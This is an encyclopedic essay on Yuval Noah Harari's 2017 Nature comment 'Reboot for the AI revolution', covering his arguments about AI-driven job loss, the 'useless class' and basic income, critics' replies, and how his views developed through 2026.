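# Yuval Noah Harari's 2017 Nature Essay "Reboot for the AI Revolution"

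## Harari's writing on AI and work before October 2017

"Reboot for the AI revolution" is an essay by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, published in the science journal *Nature* in October 2017. Harari argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would put many people out of work, and that societies would have to rebuild their economic, social and educational systems in response. He had been making the claim about work in books, talks, interviews and columns since at least early 2015.

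Harari, born in 1976, teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He trained as a medievalist and military historian, a field that Philps (2015), in *Yuval Harari on how mankind is about to control evolution*, called "somewhat obscure". He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species based on his undergraduate lectures. It appeared in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. Its sequel, *Homo Deus*, came out in Hebrew in 2015, in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017. *Homo Deus* is about the future, and one of its themes is what happens to people when machines can do their work.

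### The automation debate

Technological unemployment occurs when machines take over tasks faster than new work for people appears. John Maynard Keynes predicted it in the 1930s, and people had feared it long before then. By the time Harari took up the subject, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had famously estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computerisation.

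They started from a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and labelled each 1 or 0. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could perform every task in the job. They then described all 702 occupations in their dataset by nine scores for abilities and conditions that make a job hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the scores related to the labels, then estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations should be labelled 1. The model calculates this probability as 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), where *f* is a hidden "automatability" value for the occupation. An *f* of zero gives 50 percent, and higher values give higher probabilities.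 The 47 percent is the share of US jobs in occupations with a high probability.

The figure measures technical feasibility, as a group of specialists judged it in 2013, and is not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they could not fully capture the factors behind decisions to automate, and their method does not account for new jobs that might appear.

Harari treated Frey and Osborne's estimates as forecasts of job losses by a set date. In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), an extract from *Homo Deus* that the conference organisation TED put online in February, he gave telemarketers and insurance underwriters a 99 percent probability of losing their jobs to algorithms by 2033, and cashiers 97 percent. Frey and Osborne wrote loosely of "the next decade or two", but the question behind their labels included no date and concerned what machines could do, not whom employers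 would dismiss. Harari also explained the very low figure for archaeologists, 0.7 percent, partly by the small profit in automating their work, although none of the nine scores behind the estimates measures profit.

Economists' standard reply to such numbers was that new jobs replace old ones. Harari summarized this argument in *Universal Basic Income Is Neither Universal Nor Basic*, a June 2017 column for Bloomberg View. People had feared mass unemployment from automation since the 19th century, he wrote, but it had never come, and in the 20th century at least one new job had appeared for every job lost to a tractor or a computer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made a similar point to him in *Death Is Optional*, a 2015 conversation between the two. Kahneman recalled worrying as a graduate student, more than 50 years earlier, about computers displacing people. He said it had not been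 a serious problem then but might be now.

Harari answered both times by citing the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does finally come. The story is a reason not to dismiss the alarm, but it isn't evidence that the danger has arrived. Harari needed to explain what had changed to show that.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Harari's account starts by distinguishing intelligence from consciousness. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems such as playing chess, driving a car or diagnosing a disease, and "consciousness" to mean having feelings and experiences. In his account, the two had come together throughout history, so anyone who wanted a problem solved needed a conscious being to solve it, but computers can have intelligence without consciousness. In the conversation with Kahneman, which the website Edge published, Harari said that computers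 might never become conscious but could very quickly match or surpass people at particular tasks, and that armies and economies need only the intelligence.

He illustrated this with a taxi driver, who is more complex than a self-driving car and can do countless things it cannot. But the passenger pays only to get from one place to another quickly and cheaply, so the driver's other abilities are economically surplus. Specialisation makes workers easier to replace. A hunter-gatherer had to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and dress wounds, and a robot that could do all of that would be immensely hard to build. A cardiologist works in a much narrower niche. In the *Homo Deus* extract Harari wrote that most modern jobs leave 99 percent of human abilities unused. The figure is rhetorical, but his argument that a machine can take a job without resembling a person does not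 depend on it.

Harari called it wishful thinking to believe that people might keep some ability that machines will always lack. He argued that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation gives the same result on a wooden abacus as on a plastic one. He concluded that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones will never match, and he applied this to art as well as driving. The contestable premise is that organisms are algorithms. Even if it is true, it follows only that machines could in principle equal people at anything. The argument doesn't establish when they could do so or at what price, and the job market depends on both.

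Harari relied mostly on precedent for the timing. In 2004 Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard had named truck driving as a job that machines could not take over in the foreseeable future, and ten years later Google and Tesla were working to automate it. The episode is a good reason to distrust experts who say "never", but it is much less useful for predicting which jobs machines will take over next.

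### Manual skills, cognitive skills and the insurance agent

In the Bloomberg View column, Harari explained why earlier waves of automation ended well. He wrote that humans have two basic types of skill, physical and cognitive, and that cognitive skills include learning, analysing, communicating and judging. Past machines competed with people mainly in physical skills, so as farms and factories mechanised, people moved into service jobs that required cognitive skills, where they had no rival. Now AI was beginning to outperform them there too, and he knew of no "third field of activity where humans retain a secure edge". He had already told a London audience much the same in September 2016, according to *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* by Richard Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*.

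Harari's argument depends heavily on this step, which in turn depends on how coarsely one sorts skills. Frey and Osborne drew on economists who divided work into manual and cognitive, and also into routine and non-routine. Computers had been doing routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, for decades. Frey and Osborne, whose number Harari quoted, were much more cautious than he was on this question. They treated creative and social intelligence as separate obstacles to automation, and expected occupations that demand a lot of either to be safe for a decade or two. Harari's scheme counts both as cognitive skills, with no special protection.

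Harari's second argument was that displaced workers may struggle to retrain, even if machines do not outperform people at every job. A farm worker who lost his job in 1920 could find work in a tractor factory, and a factory worker who lost hers in 1980 could become a supermarket cashier. Both moves were between low-skill jobs and took little retraining. But a cashier who loses her job in 2040 may find that the vacancies are for software engineers or yoga teachers.

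The *Homo Deus* extract contains the best-known version of this problem. Suppose that algorithms have taken over the work of a 40-year-old insurance agent, and that a new profession, designing virtual worlds, has appeared. As in the economists' reply, an old job has gone and a new one exists. But the new job requires much more creativity and flexibility than selling policies did, and Harari invited his readers to imagine a virtual world created by an insurance agent. Even if the agent managed the move, Harari thought the job might change so much within another decade that the agent would have to start again at about 50. Algorithms might also turn out to be the better designers, in which case the new profession would employ hardly anyone. He concluded that what matters is "creating new jobs that humans perform better than algorithms".

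The example is persuasive about the agent but less so about the economy, because labour markets also adjust when young people don't train for a declining trade. The agent's daughter might design virtual worlds well. Harari's answer was that nobody knew what to teach young people.

### The useless class

If enough people fail to make such moves, they form what Harari called the useless class. They are unemployable, not merely unemployed, because machines do every job they could do, and do it better or more cheaply. He modelled the idea on the Industrial Revolution, which had created the urban working class. In March 2015 he spoke to Kahneman of "useless people". By May 2016 the phrase "the rise of the useless class" was in the press, as Slashdot's *AI Will Create 'Useless Class' Of Human, Predicts Bestselling Historian* shows.

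Harari, a military historian, worried most about the political consequences. In *Homo Deus* (2017), a talk at the Carnegie Council named after his book, he argued that 20th-century states of every kind, including dictatorships, had paid for mass schooling and health care because they needed millions of soldiers and workers. The best armies had since come to depend on small numbers of professionals and on technology such as drones. If the civilian economy changed in the same way, governments would lose their motive to look after the population. The parallel is imperfect because men the army no longer needed could still take civilian jobs, an option with no equivalent for workers the whole economy no longer needs. Kahneman asked whether the superfluous might revolt. Harari thought they would fail, as medieval peasants had, since people without economic or military value have little power to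 change anything.

### Basic income and life without work

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Harari discussed a version in which a government taxes the companies that control the algorithms and robots and uses the money to cover each person's basic needs. In an interview for TED (2017), he called UBI "a good start" but problematic, because neither "universal" nor "basic" had a clear meaning.

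Harari observed that when people spoke of universal basic income, they usually meant national basic income. Finland had begun paying 2,000 unemployed citizens about $630 a month in January 2017, but the worst job losses might fall on textile workers in Bangladesh and call-centre staff in Bangalore. He thought American voters might agree to tax Amazon to support jobless miners in Pennsylvania, but he did not believe they would send the money to Dhaka.

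Harari found the "basic" in universal basic income (UBI) no easier to define. A human body needs about 2,500 calories a day, but every society adds other needs to that, and he asked whether the payment would cover a doctorate or a treatment that slows ageing. He also doubted that UBI would make people content, because they compare their lives with those of luckier contemporaries rather than those of their great-grandparents. In June 2017 he concluded that UBI had a fair chance of improving the average person's material conditions by 2050 but would probably fail to prevent discontent.

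He was less certain about what people would do all day. In 2015 his "wild guess" was drugs and computer games. In London in 2016, Smith reported, he asked where the meaning was in a life of leisure. In the *Homo Deus* extract, which is bleaker still, he argued that people spending their days on artificial experiences would be fatal to the liberal belief that human life is sacred.

Harari then took a lighter tone in an interview, *The Post-Human World* (Thompson, 2017). He granted that most philosophers would call such a life a dystopia, but added that most religions were already virtual games, with points and penalties that correspond to nothing in physical reality. Watching his nephew quarrel with other children over invisible Pokémon had reminded him of the holy places of Jerusalem. He developed the idea in an essay for *The Guardian* in May 2017. Philosophy Talk's *Does Work Give Our Lives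 Meaning?* summarised the essay as a case for not worrying, since people who find meaning in religion, Pokémon and shopping could find it without jobs. A commentary carried by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, called the argument "a little flippant and shallow".

### What he called possible and what he predicted

Harari often said that he was not forecasting. In *Planet of the apps*, a review of *Homo Deus*, Thornhill (2016) reported his insistence that the scenarios were possibilities rather than prophecies. Harari told Kahneman that as a historian he could not judge whether the technology was feasible, and that his task was to widen the range of futures people consider. Kahneman still remarked that Harari seemed to be describing something already under way. Harari's wording varied with the claim and the date.

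| Date | Claim | Harari's wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Most people lose their economic value | "not a prophecy" | Edge |
| September 2016 | A useless class arises | "a distant possibility" | Smith |
| February 2017 | A massive unworking class arises this century | "might" | Harari, book extract |
| February 2017 | Most of the unemployed cannot move into the new jobs | "very likely" | Harari, Carnegie talk |
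| June 2017 | Hundreds of millions of jobs disappear in the coming decades | "likely" | Bloomberg View |
| June 2017 | A new unworking class arises | "might" | Bloomberg View |

By mid-2017, Harari was predicting enormous job losses and the failure of most retraining, but he still described the useless class only as a possibility. The predictions come close to implying that such a class will exist, because if hundreds of millions of jobs disappear and most of the people who held them cannot move to others, many people will be unemployable unless the new jobs are easier to learn than he expected.

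Harari hedged least about education. At the Carnegie Council he said that nobody had any idea what skills people would need in 30 years, and that most of what children were learning would be irrelevant by 2050. These claims are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know which skills people will need cannot know that most of today's lessons will be irrelevant.

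## What the Nature essay argues

*Reboot for the AI revolution* appeared online in *Nature* on 17 October 2017 and in print two days later (volume 550, pages 324–327). The journal ran it as a Comment, its format for opinion pieces, although the Hebrew University's record lists it under peer-reviewed articles. This account is based on the essay's published summary, extracts that appeared elsewhere and works that discuss it, rather than the full text, which may contain steps in the argument and qualifications that those sources leave out.

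The one-sentence summary of Harari's essay combines a forecast of mass job loss with a call for new economic, social and educational systems, which implies that the existing ones will not be enough. In his June column for Bloomberg View, Harari had called 20th-century social and economic models inadequate for the new era. He gave socialism as an example, because it assumed that the economy needed the working class.

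### The special issue

The essay was part of a special issue on the future of work. The issue's cover line was "How the Next Industrial Revolution Will Reshape the World", according to Small Business Labs' *Nature Magazine on The Future of Work* (2017). Nature's short introduction, *The future of work* (2017), repeated a World Economic Forum estimate that 65 percent of children then entering primary school would grow up to do jobs that did not yet exist. If that is right, there will be plenty of new work, but schools cannot train children for those specific jobs.

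Nature's editorial in the same issue, *Science must examine the future of work* (2017), opened with an error by Quakebot, a *Los Angeles Times* program that turns US Geological Survey announcements into news stories within minutes. In June 2017, Quakebot reported that a magnitude-6.8 earthquake had shaken Santa Barbara, but that earthquake had happened in 1925. The program had misinterpreted an update to the survey's database, and nobody checked the story before it went out.

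The editors were sure that computers would replace people in many jobs. They wanted to know how far computers would also work alongside people, and how long Quakebot and its successors would need a human supervisor. They found even the academic debate split between sceptics and "fanciful futurists", and hoped to find some middle ground by gathering evidence. They also asked researchers to study reforms that would let displaced workers keep contributing to society.

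The lead article, *The Shape of Work to Come* (Anthes, 2017), covered machine learning, the gig economy and the shortage of digital skills. It included findings from Africa and Asia by Graham and his colleague Amir Anwar, as Graham (2017) pointed out in a note with the same title. The historian Robert Allen wrote about earlier waves of job losses caused by technology. Harari's contribution was the most speculative of the three.

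### Job losses and new jobs

Harari predicted that AI would change almost every line of work, creating enormous opportunities as well as challenges. He wrote that some people expect machines to take so much work that a useless class forms, while others think automation will bring many new kinds of jobs for people and make everyone better off. He added that almost everybody agrees we should act to prevent the worst outcomes.

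This is more cautious than the summary, which assumes mass job loss. The two are compatible, since many people can lose their jobs even if new ones appear later. But the case for rebuilding the economic system is much stronger if new jobs never appear.

Agreeing that the worst case is bad does not settle what to do about it. Some measures are useful whichever forecast is right. Adult education, for example, would help people into new jobs if the optimists are right, and would help at least some of them compete for scarce jobs if the pessimists are right. A permanent income for people who will never work again is a much larger commitment, and most of it would be unnecessary if the optimists are right. So anyone deciding how much to spend still needs some idea of which forecast is more likely.

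Harari gave a reason to take the pessimists seriously. In a passage that Nature quoted, he wrote that the merger of information technology and biotechnology poses challenges "arguably bigger" than those of steam engines, railways, electricity and fossil fuels. This claim is hard to test because there is no unit for comparing the challenges. It is also about upheaval rather than the number of jobs, and people still found work after the enormous upheaval caused by steam and electricity.

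The essay also gives a hopeful example, which the editors singled out. Harari wrote that each US military drone flying over Syria provides work for 110 people, 30 to operate it and 80 to analyse the information it sends back. He suggested that carefully studying the military job market might reveal a lot about the future of civilian work. At the Carnegie Council, he had used drones to make nearly the opposite point, that armies no longer need millions of soldiers.

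The two uses don't contradict each other, because a technology can employ 110 people per machine and still employ fewer people in total than the one it replaced. The figure of 110 doesn't show whether drones add jobs, because it excludes the pilots, ground crews and soldiers who would otherwise have done the same work.

The analysts' jobs also look less secure than the example suggests. Delft Design for Values' *Keep Calm and "Reboot for AI revolution"* (2017), a response by a Dutch research group on technology and ethics, quotes the essay's description of AI as able to "analyse massive amounts of data and recognize patterns with superhuman efficiency". The 80 analysts do largely this kind of work. If software took over three-quarters of it, the drone would need 20 analysts and 30 operators, or 50 people instead of 110. New jobs processing what machines produce are safe only while people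 do them better or more cheaply than software.

### Slowing automation down

Harari wrote that governments might deliberately slow automation to reduce the shocks and allow time for readjustment. But he thought preventing automation and job loss completely would probably be "both impossible and undesirable", because it would mean giving up the technology's immense benefits.

"Impossible" is a forecast about what governments can enforce, while "undesirable" is a value judgement that weighs the benefits to some people against the losses of others. A textile worker could accept the forecast and reject the judgement. Harari also rules out only the extreme policy of preventing every job loss, which few governments would attempt. In practice, they must choose how much to delay job losses and what to do with the time.

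A hypothetical example shows how delaying job losses can help. Suppose that automation will eliminate 50,000 jobs in a country whose colleges can retrain 10,000 people a year. If all the jobs go in one year, the last workers wait about four years for a place. If the government spreads the losses evenly over five years, each worker can start retraining as soon as they lose their job. The delay helps because the colleges can retrain people during it and there are new jobs for those people to take. If there were no new jobs, the delay would only postpone their unemployment.

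### Lifelong learning and basic income

Harari called for lifelong learning, and Delft Design for Values fully agreed. The recommendation follows from his earlier argument that workers would have to retrain more than once. It assumes only that the skills people need will change, not that anyone knows which ones will matter in 2050. That makes it easier to defend than his claim at the Carnegie Council that most of what children were learning would be irrelevant by then.

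Adults who return to study need an income. Harari discussed a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the rich and big corporations, which could cushion people against job loss and free them for other work or study. Whether it would do so depends on the size of the payment, and predicting its effects would not settle whether it is fair to make the rich and the corporations pay for it.

How a government funds a basic income matters as much as the payment itself. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compared policies for an economy in which AI can do all essential work. They point out that paying everyone the same amount doesn't change the gaps between incomes. If one person has $20,000 and another has $100,000, they are still $80,000 apart after each receives $5,000. The gap narrows when the government raises the money from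 those who have more. In their model, a basic income funded by a tax on capital reduces income inequality. The payment must also grow with capital income, or it will soon count for little in a growing economy.

That supports Harari's choice of whom to tax. But capital moves across borders far more easily than workers do, so its owners have a reason to move it abroad when one country taxes it heavily. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income of this kind would probably require international coordination. No country has yet adopted a permanent one, and the evidence on how people respond comes from time-limited trials.

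### Why a national basic income stops at the border

Harari warned that national and municipal schemes might fall short because even a country that managed to collect the tax would leave out many of the people who lost their jobs. Globalisation, he wrote, has left workers "utterly dependent on markets" abroad. Automation could break up much of the trade network, "with disastrous consequences for the weakest links".

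Harari illustrates the problem with two invented countries, Northland and Southland. In Southland, 1,000 workers sew shirts for Northland's shops. Each earns $3,000 a year, or $3 million in total. A Northland company then installs robots at home that do the same sewing for $500,000 a year. The price of shirts and all other costs stay the same, so the company gains $2.5 million a year. The Southland workers find casual work at $1,000 a year, so each loses $2,000 a year and together they lose $2 million.

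The company could compensate the workers for their entire $2 million loss and still be $500,000 better off than before. If Northland taxes the company's gain at 40 percent and shares the $1 million equally among its 10,000 residents, each resident receives $100 and the workers in Southland receive nothing. Doubling the tax to 80 percent would raise $2 million, exactly what the workers lost, but Northland's residents would get $200 each and Southland would still get nothing. No tax rate can change this, because only Northland's residents qualify for the payment.

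Southland cannot easily fill the gap. If it taxes wages at 10 percent, its revenue from these workers falls from $300,000 to $100,000 just when they need help, and it has no power to tax a company that makes and sells its shirts in Northland. Futurism's *How will poor governments afford basic income?* reported that Harari, in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, worried that rich countries could afford a basic income and poor countries could not.

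The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz later worked out the general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). They wrote that when the winners and losers from a technology live in the same country, domestic policy can at least in principle compensate the losers. Domestic policy is not enough when the technology devalues what a whole country sells to the world, and no global government exists to make transfers between countries. Even if one existed, they doubted that governments would find the political will, since governments care mainly about their own citizens.

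Korinek and Stiglitz also had a reason to expect such losses. Over the previous half-century, the most successful route out of poverty had been to export cheap, labour-intensive manufactured goods, as much of East Asia did. AI and automation reduce the value of cheap labour, and the jobs that companies can move abroad may also be easier to automate. Korinek and Stiglitz stressed how uncertain all this was, and thought some countries, such as China, had changed enough to end up among the winners. Their paper describes how Harari's warning could come true, but it doesn't show that the trade network will unravel.

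*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that poorer countries may face less automation at first, but also have less of the infrastructure they need to benefit from AI. It cites global estimates of AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work current AI systems can do. These estimates cover only how much of a country's work could be automated within that country, so they would not have included the jobs that workers in Southland lost to robots in Northland.

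An obvious answer is to make basic income literally universal. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that they would greatly welcome proposals that covered all the world's citizens equally, not only those lucky enough to be born somewhere that can afford it. They gave the example of Alaska, which shares oil revenue among its residents. For now, though, they preferred that governments create jobs for everyone able and willing to work.

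A global payment would reach the workers in Southland but would not cover their losses. Suppose Southland also has 10,000 residents and the $2 million is split equally among everyone in the two countries. Each person receives $100, including the workers who lost $2,000 each. A basic income gives everyone the same amount, but the damage from a lost export industry falls on particular people and towns. A real scheme could pay far more because it would draw on taxes from the whole economy, but repairing concentrated losses would still take either a very large payment or extra help for the people who suffered them.

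Whether Northland owes Southland anything is a separate question that economics can't settle. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) offers one argument that could support such a debt. It says AI profits depend on workers, users, data, supply chains and natural resources in many countries, so the country that hosts or taxes a leading AI company doesn't have the only legitimate claim to them. This argument is strong for countries that have supplied something the company uses, but weaker for the workers in Southland, who may have contributed nothing to the robots that replaced them. Their claim rests on need, or on the view that those who gain from a change should compensate those who lose by it.

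Some remedies avoid cross-border payments. Korinek and Stiglitz proposed international tax rules that would let countries tax transactions within their own borders. Such rules would give Southland a share of what foreign technology companies earn from its customers, but nothing from shirts sold in Northland. Korinek and Stiglitz also advised developing countries to favour technologies that employ people, and to look beyond factories to farming and services for growth.

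## How the essay was received and how Harari revised its argument

Delft Design for Values published one of the first replies, an unsigned blog post, two days after the essay went online. The writer enjoyed the essay but found many of its points unconvincing, arguing that a historian should know better than anyone how well people come through adversity. The writer expected rough times but did not think AI would end that ability.

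The writer also thought that deep learning, the statistical method behind most recent AI, had given Harari too narrow a view of intelligence. A calculator lets anyone find a square root without knowing any mathematics, but a person still has to know when to use it and what for. Similarly, the writer expected AI to answer many questions better than people could, while people would still decide which questions to ask. Schools therefore needed to change radically, because pupils would have to learn to ask good questions rather than learn the answers.

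The calculator comparison describes the people who use the machine but leaves out those whose work it replaced, such as the clerks who did sums by hand for observatories and engineering firms. Harari could also accept that intelligence has many sides, since his taxi driver has many abilities that passengers don't pay for. The remaining dispute is over how many paid jobs consist of choosing which questions to ask.

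Scopus, a database of academic literature, counts 91 citations of the essay, according to the Hebrew University's record of Harari's publications. The count measures attention, since researchers may cite the essay because they agree with it, because they disagree, or just to name a popular worry. Harari's wider influence is harder to measure because researchers also cite his other works on automation. "Harari 2017" can mean the *Nature* essay, the American edition of *Homo Deus* or the Bloomberg View column, so readers have to check the reference list to see which work is cited.

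*You have been terminated*, a paper on robots and taxation, cites a 2018 text by Harari for the claim that robots and AI will lead to mass unemployment. It mentions him between a Kurt Vonnegut novel and *The Terminator*, then turns to economists for "a more balanced viewpoint". Yet the paper's own model is extreme, with robots that substitute perfectly for physical labour and an end to work as we know it. The paper uses the model to prove that this outcome is possible, but does not forecast it.

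Harari (2018) had also hedged, writing in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* only that a useless class "might emerge" by 2050. He had adapted that essay, published in *The Atlantic*, from his new book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*.

### The objection from history

The same issue of *Nature* contained "Lessons from history for the future of work", by the economic historian Robert Allen. *Nature*'s editors noted that Allen's article discussed how technology had put people out of work for hundreds of years, and added that technology had also created new roles. Bioinformatics, for example, exists only because computers generate work for scientists. The editors left open whether the trend would continue.

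Allen's later work, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), shows how long a recovery can take. It divides the last four centuries in Britain and the United States into four phases. Output per worker grew in all four, but Allen found that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew on average in only two, from 1620 to 1770 and from 1840 to the 1970s. The Industrial Revolution fell between them, so a weaver who was 20 in 1800 was 60 when the next period of wage growth began.

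Handloom weavers' wages collapsed as the power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820, according to MIT's Stone Center (2026), which drew on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

In late 2017, three historians briefed the US Congress on automation. They discussed many of the same issues as Harari's essay, though the account in Perspectives Daily (2017), a publication of the American Historical Association, does not mention him. Amy Bix traced the fear of machines from the weavers known as Luddites to the Depression, when some people called for a "science holiday", but all three historians agreed that something about the present was new.

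Louis Hyman went furthest, comparing the digital revolution to the shift from farming to industry, and was much more optimistic about it than Harari. He argued that factory work had forced people to behave like robots, so robots might as well take it over and free people for more creative work. The panel thought it neither possible nor desirable to reverse the change, much as Harari had written of preventing automation. Their remedies, which included job training, portable pensions and new labour laws, help people who move between jobs but would do little for anyone who could never find another job.

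In *The Atlantic*, Harari granted that past fears of machines had "proved to be unfounded". But he repeated the argument from his Bloomberg View column that once AI competes with people in cognitive skills as well as physical ones, they have no third kind of skill to fall back on. This is a good reason not to assume that employment will recover as it did before, but it does not show that it won't.

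Harari also conceded more than he needed to about the weavers, whose fears were well founded. Their history would have supported his argument, because it shows that workers can lose their livelihoods even when the economy later provides plenty of jobs.

### Chess and repeated retraining

The 2018 essay is more hopeful in one respect than what Harari wrote in June 2017. He expected human intelligence to stay far ahead of computers in many fields for at least a few more decades. He also expected new creative jobs to keep appearing, many of them in teams of people and AI that would outperform either working alone. His immediate worry was that unskilled workers would lack the expertise most of these jobs demanded.

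He then used chess to argue that even the new jobs might disappear. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers played better than computers alone, but then the computers became so good that their human partners lost their value. In December 2017, Google's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero had received no human strategies and had learned by playing against itself for four hours. Harari thought people might also lose their value in human-AI teams in policing, medicine and banking.

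Chess is unusually easy for a machine to learn. It has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each one. A bank cannot make the same loan a million times to learn which terms work best. AI systems can learn in other ways, so bankers could still be replaced, but the four hours AlphaZero took to learn chess are weak evidence of how soon that might happen.

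In *A New Useless Class?* (2018), the economist Jason Collins objected to the hopeful part of the argument. He pointed out that most people were worse than chess computers decades before Kasparov lost, so they would only have made a computer play worse. He called the evidence from other fields underdeveloped, but wrote that most of it also suggested that a person who can overrule an algorithm is more likely to worsen its results than improve them. Even the rare person skilled enough to help a computer might not stay useful for long.

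Collins still recommended the essay, and his criticism makes Harari's outlook bleaker. If teams of people and software seldom outperform software alone, the period of working together may be much shorter than the decades Harari expected, or may include few people. But Collins's evidence concerns individual decisions, and most jobs involve more than that, such as choosing tasks, dealing with customers and taking responsibility when things go wrong.

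Harari gave connectivity and updatability as another reason why employers might replace people, even those who do better work than a machine. Two self-driving cars that meet at a junction can act as parts of one algorithm, so they are less likely to misunderstand each other. When a laboratory produces a new medicine, nobody can inform every human doctor at once, but an update could reach billions of AI doctors in a split second. The whole network might then do better than human doctors, even if some of them were individually superior. A faulty update would also reach every patient at once, whereas human doctors don't all make the same mistake at the same time. Harari did not discuss this drawback in the passage.

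Harari expected AI to keep improving and cause "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions", so the job market would never settle down. Governments had built huge school systems for the young in the 20th century, and he thought they would now need equally ambitious ones for adults. He doubted this would be enough, because people might lack the "mental stamina" to keep starting again.

That widens the idea of a useless class. An exhausted worker who could still learn a job that machines do badly is not unemployable in the original sense. A long paid break or a better course might get that worker back into a job, but neither would help someone with no job left to learn. Harari's evidence for the stamina problem was thin. He referred to a global epidemic of stress but cited no research on how often adults can change occupation.

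He also gave irrelevance a larger political role. He wrote that the economy needed the revolutionaries of the 20th century but they lacked political power, while the supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 had political power but feared losing their economic worth. Harari admitted that most people were at best dimly aware of AI, so AI is a weak explanation for those votes. Many other things, such as the closure of a local factory, can make people fear that nobody needs them.

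### From obedient tool to agent

In 2018, Harari still thought that AI would "probably always obey its human masters". He called it a tool and a weapon, and he worried about the power it would give those masters.

By 2023 Harari was worried about AI itself. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. One of the letter's questions was whether people should automate away all the jobs, but others concerned propaganda and the loss of control over civilisation. In the *Nature* essay, Harari had considered slowing automation to give workers time to adjust. A pause in AI training would help them less, because employers could keep installing existing systems.

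The following month, Harari wrote in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* that people had always feared machines that would physically kill, enslave or replace them. He said the new danger was AI's command of language, with which it had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation". The threat to work, previously central to his argument, was now one of several.

At Davos in January 2026, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari described AI as an agent that can learn, change and make decisions by itself. He compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He predicted that AI would take over everything made of words, including law, books and religion.

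He then compared AIs to millions of immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas. They would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. They would also change every country's culture, and their loyalty would probably lie with a company or government in China or the United States. He predicted, "The AI immigrants will take many human jobs." In 2017 he had called enormous job losses "likely". The new prediction is more confident, but it is harder to check because it has no number, date or list of occupations.

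The comparison with immigrants leaves out an important economic difference. Human immigrants rent homes and buy food, so they create work as well as doing it. The money an AI system earns goes to its owners, who may live abroad and spend it there. The metaphor therefore makes the problem look smaller than it could be, and Harari's older worry about textile workers in poor countries describes it better.

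The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the session, suggested that people would go on valuing human work. She said that people still watch the Olympics although machines are faster, and that she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI. Harari replied by asking which financial adviser people would follow, a woman with a life story or an AI with no emotions but better advice.

Each example fits some jobs. People who buy a novel or a ticket to a race are often paying for the person as well as the result. Investors mostly want the returns, so Harari's adviser is in the same position as the taxi driver in his 2015 example.

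Harari discussed money again in an interview with *The Economist*, part of which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (August 2026). He said AI would be in control within ten years if its development kept accelerating, but he denied that this was inevitable and called such talk irresponsible. Elon Musk had told the magazine that governments should send cheques to people who lost their jobs to AI. Musk expected no inflation, because AI would produce so many more goods and services. Harari wondered why, in that case, Musk also wanted to save money by cutting aid to Africa. In 2017 Harari had similarly complained that people who promised a universal income usually had only their own country in mind.

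### Head, heart and hands

At Davos, Tracey asked how universities could keep people thinking. Harari said that people still thought better than AI, so teachers could tell students that they needed critical thinking and moral judgement. But he wanted universities to prepare for the time when that was no longer true. He asked how anyone would train economists once AI had created a financial system too complex for humans to understand.

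His advice in November 2026 was more practical. According to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), he said that nobody could predict the next decade. He advised people to avoid narrow skills such as coding and concentrate on head, heart and hands, roughly their intellectual, emotional and manual abilities. In 2017 he had been just as unsure about future skills, but he listed software engineering among the jobs that might still have vacancies in 2040.

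Head and hands match the cognitive and manual skills in Harari's earlier scheme, and heart looks like the third kind that he had said nobody knew of. At Davos he had said there was no evidence that AIs could feel anything, and that people's place in the world might depend on their non-verbal feelings and on wisdom that words cannot express. Such feelings and wisdom may help people keep a sense of their own worth, but they will not necessarily earn them a wage. Harari had argued since 2015 that the economy needs intelligence but not consciousness. Feelings will protect a job only where customers want a person who has them, as they may with a nurse or a teacher.

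The case for breadth is stronger. If nobody can tell which skills will keep their value, someone with several is less likely to see them all become worthless at once. But a person who divides their training three ways will usually be less expert in each area, and in 2018 Harari expected most of the new jobs to go to experts.

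## Jobs, retraining and basic income since 2017

US unemployment was about 4 percent when Harari's essay appeared in October 2017 and 4.0 percent in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Over those nine years AI became able to do a good deal of the cognitive work that Harari had expected machines to take over, so the job losses he predicted could have begun by now.

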